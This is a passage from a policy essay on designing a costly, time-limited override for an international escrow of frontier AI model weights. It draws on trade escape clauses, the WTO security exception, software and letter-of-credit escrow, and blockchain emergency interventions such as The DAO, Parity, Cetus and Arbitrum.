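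A time limit does little if the same restriction can return under another name. The European Union's steel safeguard expired in 2026, and in July the EU changed its tariff commitments on some steel products. The WTO (2026) reported that Japan thought the change was meant to keep restrictions equivalent to the old ones, while the EU denied that the new measure was a safeguard. Bloc A could likewise let a stop over biological weapons expire and ask for a new one over cyberattacks. To prevent this, the agreement could cap the total time the key stays locked after the release date, whatever the reasons. But under a 180-day cap, the model would be released even if investigators discovered a real danger on day 179.

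### Why a stop should cost something

Economists have studied promises that a government can break if it accepts a penalty. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, considers a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds badly to shocks to the country's output. Lohmann's solution is to let the government dismiss the banker, with a penalty for doing so. The government would accept the penalty in an extreme shock but not over an ordinary disagreement. Because the banker knows this, the banker changes policy when an extreme shock occurs.

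A price on using the override could have the same effect on the two blocs. Bloc B could ignore complaints about minor risks because Bloc A would not pay to act on them. If the danger were grave, Bloc B would expect Bloc A to pay, and so would have a reason to accept a safer model before anyone used the override.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, apply the idea to *escape clauses*, which let a country suspend a trade commitment without leaving the agreement. In their model, two governments trade with each other repeatedly. In each period, a government learns how much it would gain politically by protecting its own industries. It can then break the rules openly or use the escape clause at a cost *k*. There is also a limit, *K*, at which paying to use the clause is exactly as bad as leaving the agreement for good. The government acts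 as follows:

- If the gain from protection is less than *k*, it keeps its commitments.
- If the gain is at least *k*, and *k* is no more than *K*, it pays, protects its industry for one period and then returns to the rules.
- If both the gain and *k* are greater than *K*, it abandons the agreement.

If the penalty for using the clause is too small, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if the penalty is too large, a big enough shock eventually destroys the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner show that, when future pressures are uncertain, an agreement with a clause that carries a suitable penalty is at least as good for both governments as one without a clause. They also expect such a clause to make the original bargain easier to reach.

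Some evidence from trade suggests that parties use an escape clause less when they must give something up to use it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), countries that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or accept retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which carry no such obligation, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

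However, compensation does not fully explain how often countries use the safeguard clause. The WTO's founding agreements reduced the compensation in 1995, yet countries still rarely used the clause, a pattern Bown (2002) tried to explain in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* In October 2026, by contrast, the WTO's safeguards committee had a record 48 agenda items on safeguard actions. The trade record therefore suggests that compensation matters, but it does not show how much an escrow should require for a stop.

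The popularity of anti-dumping duties suggests that if an official stop is expensive, Bloc A may look for a cheaper way to get the same delay, such as delivering the test chips late, contesting a signature or ordering its companies not to cooperate. The agreement would therefore have to charge Bloc A for any delay it causes, whether or not it calls the delay a stop.

Payment is also harder to enforce in an escrow than in trade. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government pays voluntarily because it wants to keep trading with the other country. The release of an escrowed AI model happens only once. If Bloc A expects no further bargains with Bloc B, it has little reason to pay afterwards, so a custodian outside its control would need to hold the money from the start.

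Rosendorff and Milner found that major arms control treaties, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, did not allow temporary suspension, though some let a party withdraw after giving notice. They attribute this to leaders facing fewer sudden demands from voters and industries over arms control than over trade. An AI escrow would involve rival governments, as arms control does, and even more uncertainty than a trade agreement, so neither kind of agreement is a close precedent for a priced stop.

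An escape clause can also encourage the behaviour that triggers it. Bloc B may secretly train a frontier model as insurance if it expects Bloc A to stop the release. If Bloc A discovers the training, it has a good reason to stop the release.

### Pricing a month's delay

Only Bloc A knows how worried it is. Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2005) examines the same problem in trade, where each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. Charging for a stop helps because Bloc A's willingness to pay reveals something about how seriously it takes the danger.

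Suppose that Bloc A can buy a one-month stop in December 2029, and that the longer lead is worth 1 unit to it. If the model is dangerous, investigators will find out during that month and cancel the release, avoiding a net harm of 19 units. Let *p* be the chance of danger as Bloc A sees it, and *s* the share of the harm that it counts as its own. Bloc A will pay any price up to

1 + 19*sp*.

If Bloc A knows the model is safe, *p* is zero and the bloc will pay up to 1 for the delay alone. If it sees a 30% chance of danger and counts all of the harm, it will pay up to 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7. Any price between 1 and 6.7 therefore deters the false alarm and leaves the real one worth raising, so the designers have considerable room for error in setting the price.

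But most of the harm might fall on other countries. If Bloc A bears only 15% of the harm and ignores the rest, it will pay at most 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 × 19, or about 1.86, for a stop. The range of useful prices then shrinks from 5.7 units to 0.86. The table shows how sure of the danger Bloc A would have to be before it paid for a stop.

| Price of a one-month stop | Chance of danger needed if Bloc A counts all the harm | Chance needed if it counts 15% |
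|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 70% |
| 4 | 16% | Would never pay |
| 6.7 | 30% | Would never pay |

If the price of a stop were 4 units, a selfish Bloc A would let the release go ahead even if it knew the model was dangerous. At 1.5 units, it would stop the release if it saw an 18% chance of danger, but this price works only if the designers have correctly estimated the value of a month's lead. If that lead were worth 2 units instead of 1, Bloc A would buy a stop whenever it could, even for a model it knew was safe.

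Refunding Bloc A's money if investigators confirm the danger would leave more room for error in setting the price. With a 30% chance of danger, Bloc A expects to lose only 70% of the price, so the most it will pay rises from 1.86 to 2.65. Someone raising a false alarm expects no refund, so any price above 1 still deters false alarms. The range of workable prices almost doubles, to 1.65 units. But the refund also gives Bloc A a reason to bribe the investigators, and even honest investigators make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in five, the lowest price that deterred false alarms would rise from 1 to 1.25.

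The agreement could also let outside keyholders call for a stop free of charge, since most of them would gain little from delay. Bloc A might then ask an ally to call for one on its behalf, so the ally would still need to produce the evidence and win the vote.

Reviewers would later decide on refunds and further penalties. They should ask whether the evidence justified concern at the time, not only whether the model later proved dangerous. If Bloc A had to pay an extra penalty for every honest mistake, it would be less willing to report the next danger. A heavier penalty makes more sense for forging results or hiding evidence that the model was safe.

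### A penalty that AI makes trivial

A price that deters Bloc A in 2027 may be too low by 2030. Patell and Guest raise the same problem about the size of escrow deposits. If a month's lead became worth 10 units while the price stayed at 1.5, Bloc A would gain 8.5 units from every false alarm.

Patell and Guest also describe a *type shift* problem, in which a state's intentions can change as its leaders change or it gains power. The price has to deter whoever governs Bloc A in 2030, and Bloc B cannot know who that will be. Reputation may not help much either. In a later article, Lohmann argues that overriding an institution does some political damage, but a limited amount that depends on whether people notice and care. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit.

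The blocs could set the price as a percentage of Bloc A's AI revenue, which would grow with the industry. But Bloc A could hide some of that revenue, and the custodian would have to keep collecting larger deposits. Bloc A might instead pay in computing power, giving Bloc B a month's use of a fixed share of Bloc A's newest AI chips for every month of delay. That payment would gain value as AI did, provided the custodian could enforce it.

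Bloc B could also resume frontier training for as long as the stop lasted. This would remove most of what Bloc A gains from delay, however valuable the lead had become. But it would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, just after somebody had reported a serious danger. It also would not help during a short stop, because Bloc B could not rebuild a research programme in a month.

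Substitute access would compensate Bloc B more directly. Bloc A could offer monitored use of the same model with the dangerous subjects blocked, or the weights of an older model that had passed the test. If the warning were about hidden sabotage, Bloc B would need a different model. The compensation should roughly match what Bloc B loses. If it were much more than that, Bloc B might welcome false stops or plant evidence to cause them.

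### Source-code escrow

Software companies already use a kind of escrow that the depositor can hold up by objecting. A business that depends on another firm's program may worry that the firm will go bankrupt or stop maintaining it. The developer therefore deposits the source code, the version that programmers can read and change, with an escrow agent. Contracts vary, but a release often works like this:

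1. The customer tells the agent that one of the listed events has happened.
2. The agent forwards the claim to the developer.
3. The developer has a short period, often ten business days, to file *contrary instructions*. These state that the event has not happened or that the developer has put the problem right.
4. If the developer does not reply, the agent releases the code.
5. If the developer objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

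The grounds for release are narrow, but at first the developer decides whether they apply. Under a contract of this kind, it can start a dispute with a letter, without proving its objection to the escrow agent, and the stop lasts until the dispute ends. This is tolerable when a developer has gone out of business, because it may have nobody left to object and little to gain from objecting.

Bloc A, by contrast, would still exist in 2030 and would have much to gain. If it could file contrary instructions for free, it could block the release for as long as it could keep the case going. The blocs could keep the useful rule that silence leads to release, but require evidence and payment with any objection and set a deadline for the ruling.

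### Letters of credit

International trade uses a much stricter rule for payments. An exporter may not trust a foreign buyer to pay, so the buyer's bank issues an irrevocable letter of credit, a promise to pay when the exporter presents specified documents, such as proof of shipment. The buyer cannot cancel this promise on its own. The bank must pay even if the buyer complains that the goods are faulty, though the buyer can sue the exporter afterwards.

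Courts make an exception for fraud. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation*, a New York case from 1941, a buyer said that an exporter had filled 50 crates with cow hair and rubbish instead of the bristles he had ordered. The court let his suit to block payment proceed because, if the allegation was true, the exporter had deliberately sent worthless goods rather than merely poor ones.

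The exception is hard to use. In *Edward Owen Engineering v. Barclays Bank* (1978), an English company had agreed to supply greenhouses to a Libyan customer, and a bank had guaranteed the company's performance. The customer demanded payment under the guarantee, although the company had good reason to think it had broken no promise. The Court of Appeal refused to stop the bank from paying, because the company had not clearly proved fraud.

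In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code allows a court to block payment only for forgery or material fraud. The buyer must be more likely than not to prove its claim, and the court must ensure that anyone the delay might hurt is adequately protected against loss. An escrow could likewise allow a stop only on narrow grounds, set a standard of proof and protect the party that has to wait against loss.

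Such a narrow ground works because the buyer may win the money back if the bank pays a dishonest exporter, so the law can require the bank to pay before the dispute is settled. Nobody can recover released model weights in the same way. Fraud is also easier to judge than danger, since it concerns what the exporter has already done, whereas a court considering the December 2029 report would have to predict what people might do with a model. The rule for letters of credit would suit the compensation payment better than the release. Once Bloc A had delayed the model, the custodian could pay Bloc B immediately, and any dispute could be settled later.

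### The security exception in trade law

Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain listed circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Governments have disputed for decades whether the country also decides for itself that such an emergency exists, in which case the list would hardly limit what it can do.

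A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception in 2019, according to the American Journal of International Law's note on the case, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting road and rail shipments from Ukraine through Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia invoked the exception and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States agreed that the matter was not for judges to decide.

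The panel rejected both arguments. In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), it wrote that the exception was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". A panel must decide objectively whether one of the listed circumstances exists, but a country has more freedom to decide what its security requires. A legal blog post, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), explains that the second part of the test relies on good faith and involves somewhat less scrutiny.

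Russia won the case under this test, although it had said very little about the emergency. It described events in 2014 as a hypothetical situation and said it could not disclose some information. The panel found enough public evidence anyway. The UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict by December 2016, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. Bloc A could not rely on public evidence in this way, because a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may be visible only to those who can test the model.

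A real emergency can also be a pretext for measures with other purposes. *Separating the Political from the Economic* found obvious economic motives for Russia's restrictions and questioned whether Russia had applied them in good faith. In an escrow, testers could probably find something worrying in almost any frontier model, so Bloc A might use a real but minor problem as an excuse for a stop. Keyholders should therefore decide both whether the danger exists and whether it is serious enough to justify a stop.

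Panel review was also slow. Ukraine began the dispute in September 2016, and the panel published its report almost 31 months later, in April 2019. If an escrow court took that long, a 36-month-old model would lose most of its remaining value long before the court finished.

The United States has continued to resist review. In 2022 WTO panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs, and it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear the case. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States asks members to adopt an official interpretation of the WTO's security exception. Under this proposal, which *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes at length, each country would decide for itself whether an emergency exists and what action is necessary. A panel would only record that the country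 had invoked the exception. The US government argues that litigation is futile because no ruling will change a country's mind about its essential security.

The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024 but had also emphasised a remedy. A country hurt by a security measure could make a *non-violation* claim, which seeks to restore the balance of benefits without deciding that anyone broke the rules. This is close to an escape clause that requires compensation, since a government may judge its own security but other countries can ask for something in return. The 2026 article raises the question of whether the Trump administration still supports that remedy.

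An escrow might need the same compromise. A government that will not let outsiders judge a security claim about steel is unlikely to let them judge one about biological weapons. If Bloc A insisted on judging its own grounds for a stop, Bloc B could still demand that each stop be short and expensive. But nobody would check Bloc A's evidence, so the price alone would have to deter false alarms. In the earlier example, the useful range of prices was only 0.86 units wide.

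WTO members have not settled the matter. Their ministerial conference in March 2026 ended in an impasse that also held up the wider reform agenda (USTR, *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). The General Council met in October but made no decisions on reform either (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). On 24 November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States again declined (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

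Without a working Appellate Body, a country that loses before a panel can prevent a final decision by appealing "into the void", as *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes it, and can keep its restrictions in place while the appeal waits. Bloc A would have a similar reason to prolong a case if the key stayed locked until the escrow court ruled. To remove that reason, the agreement could require Bloc A to pay a monthly fee that rose the longer the case stayed open.

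## What happened when self-executing systems met an emergency

A thief can empty a smart contract in minutes, far less time than the years a trade panel can take over a dispute. The people who run blockchains have therefore had to decide quickly whether to intervene in code that was supposed to run on its own. The table lists four cases in which large sums depended on their decision.

| Case | Sum lost or locked | Who stepped in | By what authority | Time taken |
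|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, on Ethereum, June 2016 | 3.6 million ether, about $50 million | Developers, and the operators who installed their software | Only the operators' freedom to choose their software | 33 days |
| Parity wallets, on Ethereum, November 2017 | 514,000 ether, about $150 million | Nobody | None that enough people accepted | Still locked |
| Cetus, on Sui, May 2025 | $223 million | Validators | Their control over which transactions to process, then a vote | Seven days to the end of the vote |
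| Kelp, partly on Arbitrum, April 2026 | $292 million | An emergency council of 12 | The network's own rules | About two days |

### The DAO and the split in Ethereum

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. Investors sent ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a smart contract and voted on how to spend it. By the end of May 2016, the contract held about 12 million ether, roughly 14% of all ether. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words, and Ethereum promised on its website that programs would run exactly as written and that no third party could interfere.

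When an investor left the fund, a flaw in the code made the contract pay out before it updated its record of what that investor owned. On 17 June an attacker exploited this with a program that requested another payment each time it received one, collecting the same share repeatedly.

The stolen ether went into a new fund under the attacker's control. But The DAO's rules kept money in any new fund for 27 days, and withdrawing it after that would have required another proposal with its own waiting period. These delays gave everyone else about a month to respond, although nobody had designed them for emergencies.

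The developers first planned to have Ethereum's operators ignore any transaction that moved the stolen ether. They dropped this plan on 28 June, after researchers showed that attackers could exploit the change to overload the network. They then planned to rewrite Ethereum's record to move the ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw it. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the votes favoured this, although the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether. Most operators installed the new software on 20 July, and the investors got their money back.

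Some operators refused and kept running the original record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still owned the ether. Most users and businesses stayed with the rewritten version, which kept the name Ethereum and is now worth many times more. Ethereum lost a committed minority and much of its claim to neutrality because of the rescue.

No function in The DAO's contract could have cancelled the theft, but the people running the network's computers could override the contract. That power appeared in no document that an investor could have read. An escrow that relied on a public network such as drand would have the same hidden override.

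### Parity and the missing remedy

Parity Technologies made a popular ether wallet that required several signatures for each payment. To save space, hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared piece of code, which Parity had installed in July 2017 after thieves exploited an earlier version. The shared code included a function that let its owner destroy it, but Parity had never registered an owner.

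On 6 November 2017 a user registered as the owner of the code and then triggered the function, apparently by accident. The 587 wallets that depended on the code stopped working. The wallets' owners still had their keys, and anyone could see the ether on the public record, but no combination of signatures could move it.

Ethereum's operators could have repaired this as they had repaired The DAO, by agreeing to rewrite the record. In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed restoring the destroyed code. In a poll weighted by ether holdings, about 55% of the vote was against the proposal. Parity said it would not force a change that might split the network again, and the ether remains frozen.

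Several differences from The DAO help explain the refusal. The wallets held only about 0.5% of all ether, so most people had nothing to gain from a rescue. No thief was about to escape with the money, so there was no deadline. About 60% of the locked ether belonged to a project led by Parity's own founder, and opponents objected to changing the rules for insiders. Many feared that a second rewrite would make a third one normal. Ethereum's operators therefore did not extend the power they had used in 2016 to other purposes, but the refusal left blameless people without their property.

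Parity's wallets were easier to stop than advertised because the stop function had no assigned keyholder, so anyone could use it. An escrow could fail the same way if its designers added an override but guarded it less carefully than the release. The destruction was permanent, so nobody could end this false stop without help from outside the system.

### Cetus and the vote on Sui

Sui is a newer blockchain whose transactions pass through *validators*, businesses that stake the network's currency and vote in proportion to their stake. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. According to Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, the validators quickly froze most of it by declining to process transactions from the attacker's two accounts, though about $61 million was already gone.

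No vote preceded the freeze. The vote that followed concerned only what to do with the trapped money, and the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out its rules:

- Voting opened on 27 May for up to seven days, and could close after two if the remaining votes could not change the result.
- More than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes.
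- The Foundation left its own stake out of the count.
- Holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another one.

Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed on 29 May. The operators then changed Sui's software so that one named address could act as the attacker's accounts for only two specified transactions. This limit is much tighter than those on most emergency powers, and an escrow could copy it by restricting each stop order to one named release and one period. But the limit applied only to the transfer, and the validators can still agree to ignore an account at any time, because that ability comes from running the network.

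The money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the Foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor, held two keys each, so any two of them could spend it. OtterSec was to check that each payment matched the published recovery plan, and the Foundation promised to sign only if another signer could not. But the plan included a loan from the Foundation to Cetus, so those two could have moved the money without OtterSec. An escrow has the same problem if two of its keyholders have a financial tie that the designers overlooked.

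Unlike Ethereum, Sui did not split. It is harder to tell whether individual users left because of the freeze, since the $223 million theft was also a reason to leave.

### Arbitrum's standing council

In these cases, people had to find an authority after the emergency had begun. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, set one up in advance. Its token holders normally vote on changes, but a 12-member Security Council can alter the core contracts immediately if nine members sign.

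On 18 April 2026, hackers took $292 million from Kelp, a service that operates across several blockchains. Late on 20 April, Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether of the stolen funds, worth about $71.1 million, roughly a quarter of the theft. Arbitrum's notice dates the freeze to 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had already reported it shortly after midnight that morning.

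According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum with a version that could send a transaction in someone else's name. It used that version to move the thief's ether to a holding address, then restored the original contract. These steps happened in a single operation so that nobody else could use the new function. The council cannot release the ether on its own, because that requires further action by Arbitrum's governance.

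Arbitrum had never claimed to be unstoppable, and one user replied to the notice by saying that everybody knew about the council. Users disagreed about how far its power goes. One praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. Another, Robby Greenfield, wrote that the temporary function could have impersonated any account and that nothing prevents the council from adding it again. He is right about the technology. The action was narrow because nine people chose to keep it narrow, and several users complained that there are no published criteria for when the council may do this.

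Greenfield also describes how Aave, a lending service affected by the same incident, fared without such a council. It relied on ordinary governance votes to adjust its risk limits, which were too slow while about $8 billion was exposed.

The council acted again a month later, after Arbitrum's foundation told it on 22 May about a flaw in the *timelock*, a contract that delays approved changes before they take effect. According to Arbitrum's notice of 24 May, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the flaw concerned the permission to submit proposals to that contract, and no funds were ever at risk. The council finished the repair about 66 hours after the warning. The repair was not an abuse, but within five weeks the council had used the same nine-signature power to take ether from an account and to change the governance system. An escrow's keyholders should not have a general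 power to change its code merely because they need a power to stop a release.

The April freeze also left the people whose money was stolen competing for it with victims of other crimes, which the council probably did not intend. Investigators attributed the theft to a North Korean state-backed group, and American families held unpaid court judgments against North Korea. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports that on 1 May the families' lawyer posted a restraining notice on Arbitrum's public forum, with the authority of a federal court in New York. According to Unchained, the families claim more than $877 million before interest and argue that the frozen ether is North Korean property.

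Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* adds that moving the ether before a final decision could make council members, people who voted for the move, and even token holders personally liable. By freezing the ether, the council had stopped a thief from spending it but had also put it within a court's reach.

A stop in an AI escrow could have the same effect. Suppose the keyholders pause the release for 30 days, and companies with unpaid claims against Bloc B then go to court in a custodian's home country. The court might order the custodian to withhold its key share until it rules on the claims, and the release would stay blocked after the 30 days ended. Custodians facing personal liability would have good reason to obey. To reduce this risk, the blocs could choose custodians in several countries and have each host government grant the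 deposit immunity from private claims before Bloc A hands anything over.

### The European rule that requires an off-switch

Investors in The DAO learned of the override only when somebody used it. The European Union tried to address overrides in advance by requiring an off-switch in some smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. It binds those who sell applications using such contracts and those who deploy the contracts for others. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it requires robust access controls, an archive of transactions and code, a mechanism for safe termination or interruption, and consistency with the data-sharing agreement.

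In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the article in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. It argued that terms such as "robustness" lacked a clear definition or agreed standard, that the required self-assessment could be too burdensome, and that an off-switch might be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can alter. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, also calls the article impracticable and supports the deletion.

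The claim of incompatibility is only partly convincing. A permanent record prevents people from changing past transactions, but a programmer can still write a contract that blocks new ones when a keyholder orders it. The more serious objection is that users must then depend on the keyholder, and people use public blockchains largely to avoid that kind of dependence. Bloc B would object to an override for the same reason.

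Members of the European Parliament have resisted the deletion. In the *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), Brando Benifei argues that the deletion would remove minimum safeguards that keep these contracts secure and controllable, and that lawmakers should address the legal uncertainty without abolishing the whole framework. The Parity accident supports him to some extent, because the code had a termination function but no effective control over who could use it, and Article 36 requires both.

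The article remains in force for now. The June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) kept the Commission's deletion, and the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that any line of the text could still change before then.

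Even if Article 36 survives, it would give escrow designers little guidance. It requires a way to stop the contract but does not settle who should control the stop mechanism, what would justify using it or how long a stop may last. It was also written for commercial data sharing, and two governments could agree to other terms in a treaty.

### Why released weights are different

Every successful rescue here worked by changing a record of ownership. Ether is valuable because other people accept an entry in that record, so when enough of them agree to a different entry, the thief has nothing to spend. Model weights work without anyone's agreement, so Bloc B's copy would run as before even if every other government declared it invalid.

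A partial rescue is also worth much less for weights than for money. Sui's validators saved about 73% of the money by freezing it. If Bloc A destroyed 73% of Bloc B's copies of the weights, it would achieve almost nothing, because Bloc B could copy any that remained. Only interventions before the release therefore apply to an escrow of plain weights.

The DAO's waiting period is the most useful of these, because it left time between something going wrong and the point when it became irreversible. Such a delay doesn't help if release depends only on a date, since everyone has known the date for three years and the delay just moves it. But if release depends on a test, the agreement could schedule the test for 1 December 2029 and keep the key locked until 1 January. The keyholders would have a month to check whether the result was forged, and Bloc B would still get the model on the promised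 day.

A delay helps only if people can see what has happened. Anyone could see the stolen ether in the attacker's fund. But if three custodians secretly gave their key shares to Bloc B, there would be no public record and no waiting period, and Bloc A might learn of the release only when Bloc B used the model.

The blockchain cases are also weak evidence of how often people would abuse an override, because they are famous incidents rather than a representative sample. The person who lost most from each successful intervention was a thief, so it is not surprising that 90.9% of Sui's stake voted to take money from one. Stopping the escrow release would instead hurt Bloc B, which may have kept every promise. Blockchain operators also need their users, who can sell their currency and leave if they dislike a decision. Bloc B could leave too, but it could not recover the three years it had spent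 restraining itself.

The Parity wallet owners were closest to Bloc B's position because they had done nothing wrong, somebody else triggered a stop, and people who had lost nothing voted against helping them. Ethereum's operators could have restored the ether from their records, but if an accident destroyed the escrow's key shares, no outsider could restore the key, and Bloc B would depend on Bloc A's copy. The agreement could require Bloc A to make a new deposit within a week of such an accident, and to forfeit a large payment held by a separate custodian if it refused.
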